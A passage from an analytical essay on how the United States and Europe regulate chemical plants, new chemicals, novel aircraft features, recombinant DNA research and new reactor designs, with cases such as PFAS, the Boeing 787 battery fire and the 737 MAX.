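If nobody has to approve a plant in advance, the country depends more on learning from accidents. In the United States, the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, which Congress created in 1990, does much of that work. WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters* (2026) reports that the Board has a budget of about $14 million and fewer than 50 staff. The Board cannot write rules or fine anyone. OSHA and the EPA mainly look for violations of rules, while the Board investigates why an accident happened, including causes that no rule covers. The Board called the proposed changes to the Risk Management Program "a significant step backwards".

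President Trump's 2027 budget would give the Chemical Safety Board no money, on the grounds that its work duplicates the EPA's. On 26 May 2026 a tank ruptured at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 people. Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board* reports that a House committee was then considering cutting the Board's budget to about $8.2 million. In early June the committee instead approved $14 million, according to KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026), but both houses and the president still had to agree. Three seats on the Board were also vacant at the end of May, according to a congresswoman quoted in Common Dreams' *‘Profits Over Safety’*.

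### Comparing the accident records

From 2019 to 2022, as the European Commission reports, member states recorded 62 major accidents at Seveso sites. That gives a yearly rate of

62 / 4 / 11,059 = 1.4 per 1,000 sites

The American program covered about 12,500 sites and had some 1,500 accidents over ten years, according to the EPA figures in C&EN:

1,500 / 10 / 12,500 = 12 per 1,000 sites

If the number of sites has stayed about the same, the 81 accidents in 2023 come to 6.5 per 1,000 sites. The American rate is therefore roughly five to nine times the European one.

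Much of this difference probably comes from the definitions. In Europe, an accident that injures workers without killing anyone meets the injury test only if at least six of them spend a day or more in hospital. Damage on the site counts only if it reaches €2 million. An American operator must report a release from a covered process that causes any injury, significant damage on site or an evacuation nearby. The European count is also incomplete, because reports can take two years to reach the database. The database lists 24 major accidents for 2021 but only 6 for 2022.

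Death counts depend less on how an accident is defined. The American sites had nearly 60 deaths in ten years, or about 0.5 a year per 1,000 sites. The Commission's report gives 40 deaths over its four years in the text but 24 in a chart, which works out at between 0.5 and 0.9 a year per 1,000 sites. Europe's death rate is therefore no better than that of the United States.

That comparison isn't fair either. The American program covers many small sites, since its threshold for ammonia is about 4.5 tonnes and Europe's is 50. It leaves out deaths from explosives and ammonium nitrate, which Europe counts, so the 15 deaths at West are not in its total. The periods differ, and with so few deaths a single bad accident can change the rate. The Commission treats its low accident numbers as evidence that the Directive works, but it hasn't compared them with numbers from similar plants outside the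 Directive. A better test would count the same kinds of accident at the same kinds of plant, such as refineries of similar size and age, on both sides of the Atlantic.

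## Permission to sell a new chemical

Laws on new chemicals control the product instead of the site, because a chemical plant can run for decades without an accident and still sell something that harms people who live nowhere near it. The authority has to predict how thousands of customers will use and dispose of a substance. It also has fewer ways to correct a mistake than a regulator of plants does, because nobody can withdraw a chemical that is already in rivers and people's blood.

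### Ninety days' notice

The U.S. Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) in 1976. It covers industrial chemicals, while drugs and pesticides have their own laws. A company that wanted to make or import a new chemical had to send the EPA a premanufacture notice at least 90 days beforehand. The EPA could extend the review to 180 days, but if it did nothing by the deadline, the company could start. Before 1962, American drug makers could similarly start selling a new drug if the regulator did not act in time.

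The company had to describe the molecule, its intended uses and the expected volume, and hand over any test results it already had, but it did not have to run any tests. In 2005 Congress's auditors reported an EPA estimate that only about 15% of notices included health or safety test data. When data were missing, reviewers compared the molecule with similar ones that had been tested, a method that works well for a close relative of a familiar solvent but badly for a molecule from an unfamiliar family. The EPA could order tests, but it usually had to find first that the chemical might present an "unreasonable risk", which was hard to do without data.

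Congress did not define "unreasonable risk." In guidance from before the reform, the EPA said that deciding whether a risk was unreasonable meant weighing the probability and severity of harm against the benefits society would lose through regulation.

Companies filed 40,151 premanufacture notices between 1979 and June 2016, according to EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016*. The agency issued 1,729 consent orders, which set conditions on a chemical, and companies withdrew another 2,082 notices when they saw that the EPA was about to act:

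(1,729 + 2,082) / 40,151 = 9.5%

EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* reports that the agency "dropped" about 80% of new chemicals from review, which allowed them onto the market. The agency attached rules on later uses to some of the others.

The Act let the roughly 62,000 chemicals already in commerce stay on the market without even a notice to the EPA. The agency could restrict one of them only by proving that it posed an unreasonable risk and choosing the least burdensome remedy. In 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of an asbestos ban that the EPA had worked on for ten years, and the agency did not attempt another such ban before the law changed.

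### A finding for every chemical

In June 2016 Congress amended the Act, and the EPA now has to make a finding on every new chemical before anyone may manufacture it. The change took effect at once, so the agency had to go back over about 115 notices that were already partway through their 90-day review (EPA 2016).

The EPA can make any of five findings. If it finds that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, the company can start without restrictions. If the chemical may present such a risk, if there is too little information to tell, or if people and the environment will be substantially exposed to a large volume of it, the EPA must issue an order. An order might require gloves and respirators, limit releases to water, or forbid manufacture until the company has done certain tests. If the EPA finds that the chemical does present an unreasonable risk, it must restrict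 or ban it. The agency may no longer consider cost when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable, which is similar to the rule for adequate protection at reactors. It must consider reasonably foreseen uses as well as those the company intends.

By April 2025, the EPA had completed reviews of 2,267 notices under the new law. It allowed 777 chemicals or new uses without restrictions (34%) and 1,001 with restrictions (44%), and companies withdrew 466 notices (21%). The EPA issued orders blocking only 23 (1%), and a court later overturned nine of those orders. The EPA now attaches conditions to far more new chemicals than it did before 2016.

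The statute's wording left the EPA plenty of room to set policy. In the 2019 fiscal year, the agency cleared 66% of completed cases without restrictions, compared with 14% in 2023. Much of the difference came from how officials treated uses that the company did not intend but others might adopt. In 2019 they often cleared the chemical and covered those uses with a separate rule, which requires a new notice before anyone begins them. They stopped relying on this method in 2021. EPA (2019) had described the agency's approach as a working one that would change with experience. The agency has not returned to its 2019 approach under President Trump. National Law Review's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) counts only 13 "not likely" findings in the first half of 2026.

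### Missed deadlines

The EPA still has 90 days to decide, with limited extensions, but it rarely meets this deadline. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined reviews completed from 2017 to 2022. Its report *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that the EPA typically met the deadline less than 10% of the time and struggled to recruit and train enough staff. When the EPA misses the deadline, it must refund the company's fee, but the company must keep waiting for a decision.

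The size of the queue shows how far behind the agency is. In a steady system, the number of cases pending equals the number that arrive each year multiplied by the years each one takes. The EPA received 192 notices in fiscal 2024, so if every review took 90 days there would be

192 × 90/365 = 47 notices pending

On 1 April 2025, the EPA had 427 new chemicals under review. At the 2024 rate of 216 completed reviews a year, these would take about two years to finish. The EPA was not responsible for all of the delay, since 136 of the 427 were waiting for the company to send information or sign an order. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, later counted 453 chemicals under review, 307 of them for more than a year.

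Before the reform, the EPA made findings on 20% of premanufacture notices. It now makes them on every notice, but companies send fewer. They sent about 620 a year in the early 2010s, so the agency made perhaps 125 findings a year. The 192 notices of 2024 require about one and a half times as many. The EPA says that the reform increased its workload about fivefold, which would be right if the number of notices had stayed the same. Each finding probably takes more work than it used to, but staffing and procedure must explain much of the delay.

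Industry witnesses blame the delays for the fall in notices. At a House hearing in January 2026, John Carey of the fragrance and nutrition company dsm-firmenich said that premanufacture notices had dropped from 593 in 2015 to 154 in 2025, and that innovation had moved abroad (Mondaq's *House Subcommittee Holds Hearing On Legislation To Modernize TSCA* (2026) summarises the testimony). The number of chemicals that companies began to make also fell, from about 400 a year in 2010–14 to 110 in 2021–24, but it had already dropped to 267 in fiscal 2015, before the reform. The fee for a notice then rose from $2,500 to $16,000 in October 2018, and notices halved the following year. As with the drugs Peltzman studied, the law coincided with other changes, and nobody knows how many of the missing chemicals would have been useful or safe.

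### "No data, no market"

The European Union's main chemicals law, REACH (registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals), has been in force since 2007. Its basic rule is "no data, no market". Any company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must first register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) in Helsinki and include safety data. Each higher tonnage band adds further requirements.

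| Tonnes a year, per company | Main data required |
|---|---|
| Under 1 | No registration |
| 1 to 10 | Physical properties; skin and eye irritation, allergy, gene damage, short-term poisoning; effects on water fleas and algae; whether the substance breaks down |
| 10 to 100 | 28-day animal study, screening for effects on reproduction, short-term fish test, written safety assessment |
| 100 to 1,000 | 90-day animal study, effects on the unborn, long-term tests on water life |
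| 1,000 or more | Fuller study of reproduction, effects on the unborn in a second species, sometimes a cancer study |

Tonnage is an easily measured stand-in for exposure, and it keeps the cost of testing in proportion to sales, but half a tonne of a very toxic, long-lasting substance needs no registration. A company can also sell a high-tonnage substance before the larger animal studies are done. To limit the use of animals, it must propose those studies to ECHA and wait for a decision before running them.

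Europe did not exempt old chemicals permanently. It had listed about 100,000 substances on the market in 1981, and companies that still sold them in quantity had to register them by 2010, 2013 or 2018, with the earliest deadline for the largest volumes and some of the most dangerous substances. The American reform of 2016 instead told the EPA to evaluate old chemicals itself, at least twenty at a time, with about three years for each. Some 42,000 chemicals are in active use in the United States, so at that minimum pace the work would take

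42,000 / 20 × 3 = 6,300 years

Most of the 42,000 chemicals will never need a full evaluation, but the EPA has been slow to evaluate even the first group. A court has ordered it to finish ten evaluations by the end of 2026.

When a company registers a substance, ECHA has three weeks to check that the file is complete. The check does not cover the quality of the data, and registration does not amount to approval. If the company hears nothing, it can go ahead. Two other procedures come closer to controlling the substance itself. A restriction bans or limits a substance, or one of its uses, throughout the EU, but the authorities must first show that the risk is unacceptable. Authorisation puts the burden of proof on the user. Once the EU lists a substance of very high concern, such as one that causes cancer, nobody may use it after a set date without permission. A company that applies in time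 can continue using it until the decision. The applicant must show either that it adequately controls the risk, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

Nobody judges most files in advance, so the system relies heavily on companies to fill them in honestly and competently. German government scientists examined about 1,800 files for substances in the top tonnage band and reported in 2018 that roughly a third broke the data requirements, about a third met them, and the rest were too complicated to classify without closer study. Some companies had replaced a required test with an argument that a similar substance was harmless, without justifying the comparison. ECHA found important gaps in around 70% of the files it examined in detail, but it had picked many of them because they looked weak. The EU has since raised the minimum share of files that ECHA must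 check from 5% to 20%. A company whose file fails the check can usually keep selling while it produces the missing data.

### The PFAS compounds

PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances) are thousands of chemicals with bonds between carbon and fluorine, which are among the strongest in chemistry. PFAS repel water and grease and survive heat, so manufacturers use them in non-stick pans, raincoats, fire-fighting foam and computer chips. The strength of these bonds also keeps many PFAS from breaking down in nature.

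The American company 3M began making the fluorine compounds PFOA and PFOS around the late 1940s, when no law required companies to give notice of a new chemical or test it. By the mid-1970s, scientists had found compounds of this kind in the blood of 3M's workers and of the general public. TSCA came into force at about the same time and grandfathered both chemicals. 3M announced in 2000 that it would stop making them. In 2005 DuPont, which used PFOA to make Teflon, agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty over claims that it had withheld evidence of risk from the EPA. A panel that studied people living near DuPont's plant in West Virginia reported in 2012 that PFOA was probably linked to six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer.

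The EPA set the first enforceable national limits for PFOA and PFOS in American drinking water in April 2024, at 4 parts per trillion each, more than seventy years after production began. Water utilities originally had until 2029 to comply, but the EPA said in 2025 that it would extend the deadline to 2031. 3M agreed in 2023 to pay water suppliers at least $10.3 billion.

Nobody in 1950 could have written the 2024 limit, because it rests on decades of blood samples and disease records. But even the lowest REACH band requires a test of whether a substance breaks down, and PFOA would have failed it. Failing would not have proved that PFOA was harmful, but officials would have known that any mistake would be permanent. Arrow and Fisher's argument for waiting is strongest in that situation.

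Later reviews of individual PFAS did not solve the problem either. In 2009 the EPA allowed DuPont to make GenX, a replacement for PFOA, under an order to capture 99% of emissions. GenX turned up in North Carolina's Cape Fear River, a source of drinking water. The company's plant there had been releasing it for decades as a by-product of another process, which the order did not cover. In 2021 the EPA set a lower safe daily dose for GenX than it had set for PFOA in 2016.

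Grandfathering also protected an old process. Inhance, a Texas company, hardens plastic containers with fluorine, and the EPA discovered that this created PFOA and related chemicals. In December 2023 the agency ordered the company to stop. A federal appeals court overturned the orders in March 2024, because a process Inhance had used for decades could not count as a "significant new use". The EPA could still act under the slower procedure for existing chemicals.

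Some PFAS also entered the market through exemptions. A company that plans to make no more than 10,000 kilograms of a chemical a year can apply for an exemption with a 30-day review. Tracey Woodruff, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, told the House hearing that the EPA had granted such exemptions for more than 600 PFAS. Bergeson & Campbell, a law firm for chemical companies, notes that an EPA rule made all PFAS ineligible in December 2024. Environmental groups consider the rule too weak for other long-lasting chemicals and have challenged it in court.

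The United States still lacks a full account of the PFAS that companies have made. A rule from October 2023 would require companies to report this information (Bergeson, 2026, *What Is Happening with EPA's TSCA Section 8(a)(7) PFAS Reporting Rule?*), but the EPA has postponed reporting until as late as January 2027. In August the Senate rejected a Democratic bill to bring the date forward, with Susan Collins the only Republican in favour (Borst, 2026, *Senate blocks move to scrap new PFAS reporting deadline*). Five European countries proposed in 2023 to restrict more than 10,000 PFAS together, with exceptions for particular uses. Restricting them as a group would stop companies from replacing one with a similar, untested chemical, but it would also restrict some that may do little harm.

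### When the authority says nothing

Every approval system needs a rule for what happens when the authority does not answer. Suppose companies submit 200 new chemicals a year, 1 in 20 is unsafe, and the staff can review only 150. If silence counts as consent, 50 chemicals go on sale unreviewed each year, and two or three of them are unsafe. If silence counts as refusal, those 50 stay off the market, but the queue grows by 50 a year, and about 47 of those are safe.

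A staff shortage at the EPA also affects different people under the two rules. Under the 1976 Act, a company lost nothing when the EPA had too few toxicologists. The people who might be harmed did not know that a review had been skipped, and could rarely trace an illness to the chemical decades later. Since 2016, the shortage has cost companies money immediately, and they complain to Congress. That gives them a reason to support more funding for the agency, but also to ask for weaker tests and more exemptions.

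The rules must also settle what happens when data are missing. American law makes companies wait for the EPA's decision but sets no minimum tests for a new chemical, so reviewers spend time estimating what a test could have measured. In the EU, a company must submit a complete file of the required data to register, but it can then sell the chemical before anyone has judged the data. ECHA therefore needs few reviewers at first but many later to find the bad files, when the chemicals are already on sale. That is tolerable for a substance that breaks down within weeks, but for a persistent one like PFOA, the authority would need to have the data and judge them before the first sale.

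### Proposals to change both systems

House Republicans published a draft bill in January 2026 that would make new chemicals easier to approve. According to Bergeson & Campbell's *House Releases Discussion Draft Of Legislation To Modernize TSCA* (2026), the EPA would review only the uses that the company names. It could find that a chemical may present an unreasonable risk only if that risk was "more likely than not" to occur, so a chemical with a 40% chance of causing unreasonable harm would pass. The EPA would no longer have to issue orders to control a risk. It could also exempt a chemical approved by another member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. That exemption would need careful drafting, because the European Chemicals Agency registers most chemicals without approving them.

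The Senate draft followed in February. *Proposed TSCA Amendments* (Marrapese, 2026) describes it as narrower, with most of its changes confined to new chemicals. The draft would sort new chemicals into tiers and exempt some that are even slightly less toxic than one already on the market, according to The New Lede's *Senate GOP backs speedier chemical reviews; Dems cite health risks*. Others could skip review if they count as equivalent to a listed chemical. Michal Freedhoff, who ran the EPA's chemicals office under President Biden, objected that the agency has never reviewed most of the listed chemicals (Chemical Processing's *TSCA Reform Draft Sparks Senate Debate Over Chemical Safety, Innovation*). New chemicals that resemble old ones would then get the exemption that the old ones received in 1976.

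Supporters have a fair complaint about the present system. Richard Engler, a chemist at Bergeson & Campbell, told senators that the EPA restricts even biodegradable substances that its own Safer Choice programme lists as safer ingredients (National Law Review's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* (2026)). Reviewers who spend months on these have less time for chemicals that might prove as harmful as PFAS. Freedhoff agreed that faster review of closely similar chemicals could help. But she said about a quarter of the EPA's staff had left within a year, and the agency could not carry out the draft's new duties without more people.

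Congress postponed the amendments as the midterm elections approached. It extended the EPA's power to charge fees for reviews only until 11 December 2026 (National Law Review, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026). Democrats won both houses in November (Aidala, *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, 2026), so the draft amendments are unlikely to pass in their present form.

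The European Commission has been trying to revise REACH since 2020, when it promised a proposal within two years. The ideas it put to member states in 2025 included registrations that expire after ten years, stronger powers to cancel a company's registration if it does not supply missing data, and a duty to notify regulators of polymers, which are exempt from registration and include many PFAS. The Commission planned to publish a proposal by the end of that year, but in September its Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the evidence behind draft laws, rejected the impact assessment, and the Commission missed that deadline.

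## Licensing a technology for which no standard exists yet

An authority that must license a new kind of aircraft battery, or a reactor cooled by molten salt, may have no list of tests to check it against. Officials have such a list for an unknown molecule because toxicologists have spent decades working out what to measure. For a new battery or reactor, engineers would need experience of running it to write the list, but nobody may run it until the authority has decided that it is safe.

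David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a general form of this problem in 1980. When a technology is new, a government can redirect it cheaply but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. PFOA is a good example of this "Collingridge dilemma". Collingridge concluded that early decisions will often be wrong, so governments should prefer technologies that they can correct cheaply.

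Simple statistics show why a new machine can't prove its safety from its own record. If a part fails with probability p in each hour of use, the chance that it runs for n hours without failing is about

e^(−pn)

If a system fails at an average rate of p per hour, the chance that it runs for n hours without a failure is about e^(-pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. An engineer who wants to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p needs about 3/p hours without a failure. For a rate of one in 10 million hours, that means 30 million hours, or seven and a half years for a fleet of 1,000 airliners that each fly 4,000 hours a year. For the NRC's limit on core damage, one in 10,000 years of reactor operation, it means 30,000 years, and all the world's commercial reactors together have run for only about 20,000. An authority that licenses a new technology has to rely on other evidence,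 such as calculations, tests on parts, or trials of a smaller version.

### A rule for one aircraft

Aviation law has a procedure for approving designs that existing rules do not adequately cover. An American airliner needs a type certificate, in which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) confirms that the design meets the airworthiness regulations. If the regulations lack an adequate standard for an unusual feature, the FAA writes "special conditions" for that design alone before the aircraft carries passengers. These conditions must provide the same level of safety as the ordinary rules.

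Boeing wanted to use two large lithium-ion batteries in its 787, but the existing rules were written for older types of battery. A lithium-ion cell stores more energy for its weight, but its liquid can burn, and an overheated cell can go into thermal runaway, in which heat speeds up the reactions that produce it. In October 2007 the FAA issued *Special Conditions* (2007) for the 787's batteries. The copy in a National Transportation Safety Board accident report lists nine conditions, which replaced four paragraphs of the ordinary rule. The first required safe temperatures and pressures under all foreseeable charging and discharging conditions. The second required a design that ruled out self-sustaining, uncontrolled rises in temperature.

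On 7 January 2013, cleaners found smoke in the cabin of a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston. The passengers had already left, and one firefighter received minor injuries, according to NTSB's *Boeing 787 Battery Fire*. Nine days later a battery overheated on another 787 in Japan, and regulators grounded the fleet worldwide. The first airline to resume flights did so on 27 April, according to the aviation news service AIN (2014).

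The NTSB concluded that one of the battery's eight cells had short-circuited internally and that thermal runaway had spread to the neighbouring cells. Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that a short circuit would make only the affected cell vent, without a fire. According to AIN's *NTSB Cites Deficient Safety Assessment by Boeing in 787 Fire* (2014), Boeing gave no engineering justification for this assumption and did not consider what would happen if it was wrong. FlightGlobal reports that the NTSB also blamed the FAA for failing to notice the weakness during certification.

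Boeing had predicted one battery failure in 10 million flight hours, and two happened within the first 100,000 (AVweb's *Battery Short Circuit Led To 787 Fire* gives both figures). At the predicted rate, the expected number of failures in 100,000 hours is 0.01, and the chance of two or more is about

0.01² / 2 = 1 in 20,000

so the prediction was almost certainly wrong.

The FAA had identified the right danger in its second condition more than five years before the fire, but the proof of compliance was inadequate. During development, the battery's maker had driven a nail into a cell to cause a short circuit, and the cell had vented smoke without setting the others alight. Boeing took this as evidence of what any internal short circuit would do in an installed battery. Japanese investigators also thought that inappropriate testing might have contributed to the second incident. A performance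 standard lets the maker choose the design, but somebody still has to choose a test that reproduces the real failure, and for a new technology that choice is largely guesswork.

Investigators never established exactly why the battery cells short-circuited. Boeing added insulation between the cells and put each battery in a steel box that vents smoke and gas outside the aircraft. With this approach, known as defence in depth, the aircraft should survive a battery fire even if its cause is unknown. In 2014 the NTSB sent the FAA five recommendations on testing these batteries and certifying new technology. It asked for tests that force a cell into thermal runaway in a battery installed as it would be on the aircraft, and suggested that the FAA bring in a panel of independent experts early in the certification process.

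### When the maker does the assessing

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it lets manufacturers' employees make many findings of compliance on its behalf. Boeing's staff have done this under a company-wide authorisation since 2009. The arrangement works well for routine matters, where the rules are detailed and the tests are familiar. It can go wrong with something new, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in 2017.

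The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail at once from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not submitted certification documents describing this change. The FAA's test pilots knew of it, but key certification engineers did not.

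In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings triggered MCAS, an automated flight-control system, on two Boeing 737 MAX flights, one in Indonesia and one in Ethiopia. The pilots could not regain control, and 346 people died. After the first crash, FAA analysts had estimated that the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on a repair. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, and U.S. airlines could not fly it again until November 2020.

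The FAA wrote no special conditions for MCAS. An authority can write them only if it knows that a feature is novel, and the company has a reason to present the feature as familiar. According to a congressional investigation, Boeing employees discussed in 2013 describing MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function could require more certification work and pilot training. The managers at Flixborough treated their bypass as routine plumbing out of ignorance, whereas Boeing's employees had worked out the consequences of calling MCAS new.

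In December 2020, Congress let the FAA keep delegating findings to manufacturers, but barred it from delegating those on critical new features of an airliner until the agency itself has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. This limit is sensible because an outsider's doubts are most useful where there is no tested rule to apply. However, the FAA missed an unsupported assumption about the 787's battery even though it had set special conditions for the battery and given it attention.

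### A halt by the researchers themselves

Another response is to stop work until somebody has written a standard. Biologists did this in 1974, soon after learning to join DNA from different organisms. Some worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer, though nobody had evidence either way.

In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment: those that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and those that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. Researchers seem to have complied. Other work with recombinant DNA (DNA joined in this way) continued, although Berg and his colleagues had asked for caution with animal genes.

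About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the postponed work could go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated risk, but that a few experiments were too dangerous to do. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much American biomedical research, turned these conclusions into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

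The guidelines combined physical and biological containment. Physical containment had four levels, from P1, an ordinary laboratory with careful habits, to P4, a sealed facility with airlocks and showers. Biological containment had three levels, which depended on the bacteria used. At the middle level, EK2, researchers had to use a strain so weakened that no more than one cell in 100 million would survive or pass on its new DNA outside the laboratory. A scientist who wanted to insert DNA from monkeys or other primates could use the strictest laboratory with an EK2 strain, or the next strictest laboratory with bacteria that had also passed tests in animals.

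The two barriers were meant to multiply. Suppose that somebody spills 10 millilitres of culture with a billion cells in each millilitre. With an EK2 strain, the number of survivors is at most

10 × 1,000,000,000 / 100,000,000 = 100

so weakened bacteria alone would not have been enough for a really dangerous gene, and the laboratory had to make a spill unlikely to reach the outside.

NIH had no accident record to work from, so its containment levels were informed guesses, and probably too high. In 1977 a meeting of specialists concluded that the standard laboratory strain could not become an epidemic germ. NIH scientists then gave mice bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus, and found that the DNA in this form was far less infectious than the virus itself. NIH relaxed the guidelines from 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only light precautions or were exempt.

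A standard that starts strict and loosens has a political advantage over one that starts loose, because the people it regulates tend to welcome the changes. Massachusetts wrote its boiler rules against the wishes of people who already owned boilers. Scientists bound by NIH's rules on recombinant DNA research, by contrast, were happy to supply evidence that a precaution was unnecessary and ask NIH to relax it. The strict start also caused little delay. The voluntary halt lasted about seven months for most of the research, and American patients could get human insulin from modified bacteria by 1982.

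The biologists had favourable conditions, because few laboratories had the skill to do the experiments, most depended on the same funders, and almost nobody had a product to sell. The guidelines governed research itself, as proposals to approve AI training runs in advance would. But NIH enforced them mainly by threatening to withdraw grants, so compliance was voluntary for private companies. Critics objected that scientists had decided among themselves what risks the public should accept. In 1976, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended some of the work at Harvard and MIT until a panel of residents had studied it. The panel accepted the NIH guidelines with some additions.

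The halt that Berg's letter called for was useful because researchers kept learning while it lasted. It postponed only a small part of the field's experiments, and researchers could test the suspected danger inside strong containment. If the letter had stopped all work with recombinant DNA, nobody would have discovered that the first precautions were too strict.

### Rules that do not name a technology

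The NRC has tried to write a standard broad enough for reactors that nobody has built. It wrote its older rules mostly for water-cooled reactors, so other designs needed exemptions. In 2019 Congress told the agency to produce a "technology-inclusive" alternative by the end of 2027. The NRC published that alternative, Part 53, on 30 March 2026 as *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), and it took effect on 29 April.

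Part 53 has two main safety tests. The first applies to design-basis accidents and fixes a number. A person at the edge of the controlled area around the plant must not receive more than 25 rem in any two hours after the release begins, and a person at the outer boundary of the thinly populated zone beyond it must not receive more than that while the radioactive cloud passes. Under the estimate used earlier for the American dose limit, 25 rem carries a risk of fatal cancer of

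25 × 5/10,000 = 1.25%

The rule, which the NRC last revised in April, states that this dose is a reference value for judging designs and is not an acceptable dose for the public in an emergency. The figure comes from the 1962 siting criteria. According to an NRC history, some people in the AEC had thought it premature to set such criteria so early in the industry's life.

The second test covers every other event the applicant has to consider, from expected faults to very unlikely accidents. The applicant must calculate the risk to the public and show that it meets objectives "acceptable to" the NRC (eCFR, *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents*). The rule sets no numerical limit. An applicant could propose the 1986 health goals, but the agency decides case by case whether the objectives are acceptable.

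As a further limit on how far the applicant may trust its own calculations, the safety analysis for these other events may not rest on a single piece of equipment, human action or procedure, "no matter how robust". This preserves defence in depth, although Part 53 drops the single-failure rule. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) notes that an applicant can count the reactor's natural behaviour as one of its protections. Part 53 also leaves out the general design criteria of 1971, which are themselves incomplete. A copy on CustomsMobile from August 2026 still includes a note that the minimum redundancy for some safety systems has "not yet been developed or defined".

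Lawyers who advise reactor companies welcome the flexibility but expect using it to be hard work. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) points out that an applicant freed from detailed rules must instead build and defend a complete safety argument, with much more risk analysis. Part 53 is closer to a British safety case than to the older American rules, and it depends just as much as a safety case does on reviewers whose expertise matches the applicant's.

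Part 53 solves the problem of rules that don't fit new reactor designs, but it can't make up for a lack of operating experience. A probabilistic risk assessment needs failure rates, and molten-salt pumps have a much shorter record than water pumps. The applicant has to use a combination of analysis, test programmes, prototypes and operating experience to show that its safety features work. Most of that evidence doesn't exist until somebody builds the first reactor of its kind.

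### Test reactors without an NRC licence

The Department of Energy can authorise such a reactor itself. It has regulated its own research and weapons reactors since the NRC began work in 1975. An executive order of May 2025 directed the Department to use this power for private designs, with the goal of starting at least three test reactors outside the national laboratories by 4 July 2026. In August 2025 the Department chose 11 projects from 10 companies for its Reactor Pilot Program. The companies pay all the costs. They will still need an NRC licence to sell power from a commercial plant.

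Four test reactors had reached criticality, meaning a chain reaction that sustains itself, by the deadline. Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026) gives the dates:

| Company | Reactor | Place | First criticality, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antares Nuclear | Mark-0 | Idaho National Laboratory | 4 June |
| Valar Atomics | Ward 250 | Utah | 18 June |
| Deployable Energy | Unity | Idaho National Laboratory | 30 June |
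| Aalo Atomics | Test reactor | Idaho National Laboratory | 4 July |

Deployable Energy was part of a related programme, the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad, so the pilot programme accounted for three of the four. Only the Utah reactor was outside a national laboratory. By late November, Freedom Bunker counted seven new small designs that had reached criticality that year, including two experiments at a government centre in Nevada.

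The first reactors ran at almost no power. The Department of Energy describes the Antares test as a "zero-power" demonstration and uses the same term for Valar's (Department of Energy, 2026). Such a test shows whether the designers calculated the chain reaction correctly, but it provides little evidence about whether the reactor can remove heat or how its materials will age. It is also much safer than full operation, because the fuel builds up hardly any of the radioactive material that makes an accident dangerous.

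Fermi 1 shows how much a zero-power test can miss. The reactor first reached criticality in August 1963, but the loose plate didn't block its coolant until three years later, when operators were raising the power. Some of the new companies plan longer tests. Antares has dismantled Mark-0 to make room for a successor, which it wants to run at full power for six months in 2027. Radiant, another company in the programme, plans a campaign equivalent to 60 days at full power.

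A private developer goes through five stages before start-up. It signs a partnership agreement with the Department, then a nuclear safety design agreement, which settles the approach to safety. Next it submits a preliminary safety analysis and, when the design is complete, a final one documenting how it will operate the reactor safely. Officials then carry out a readiness review of the plant and its staff, after which the Department can authorise start-up. The Vanguard USA reports that Last Energy, whose pilot reactor is in Texas, had its preliminary analysis approved in May and its final one in October.

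The two analyses resemble those for an NRC construction permit and operating licence, and the readiness review works as a hold point. But the process does not include the public hearing that the NRC must hold before construction. The American public radio network NPR (2025) reported that the NRC's role was only to consult. NPR also saw an email in which the Department's nuclear office asked universities for volunteers to help speed up safety reviews.

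### The rewritten safety orders

The Department regulates its reactors partly through internal directives called orders, which it can change without public comment. In autumn and winter 2025 it rewrote more than a dozen of them for the new reactors and shared them with the companies but not the public. NPR revealed this in January in *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026). The Department posted the orders on a public website the next month (NPR, *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public*, 2026).

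The new versions are about a third as long as the originals, a cut of about 750 pages. The Department replaced seven security directives, totaling more than 500 pages, with one 23-page order. It dropped ALARA and the duty to name an engineer responsible for each critical safety system. It used to prohibit most discharges of radioactive material into public sewers, but now says that companies "should" avoid them. It also raised the worker radiation dose at which it must open an official accident investigation.

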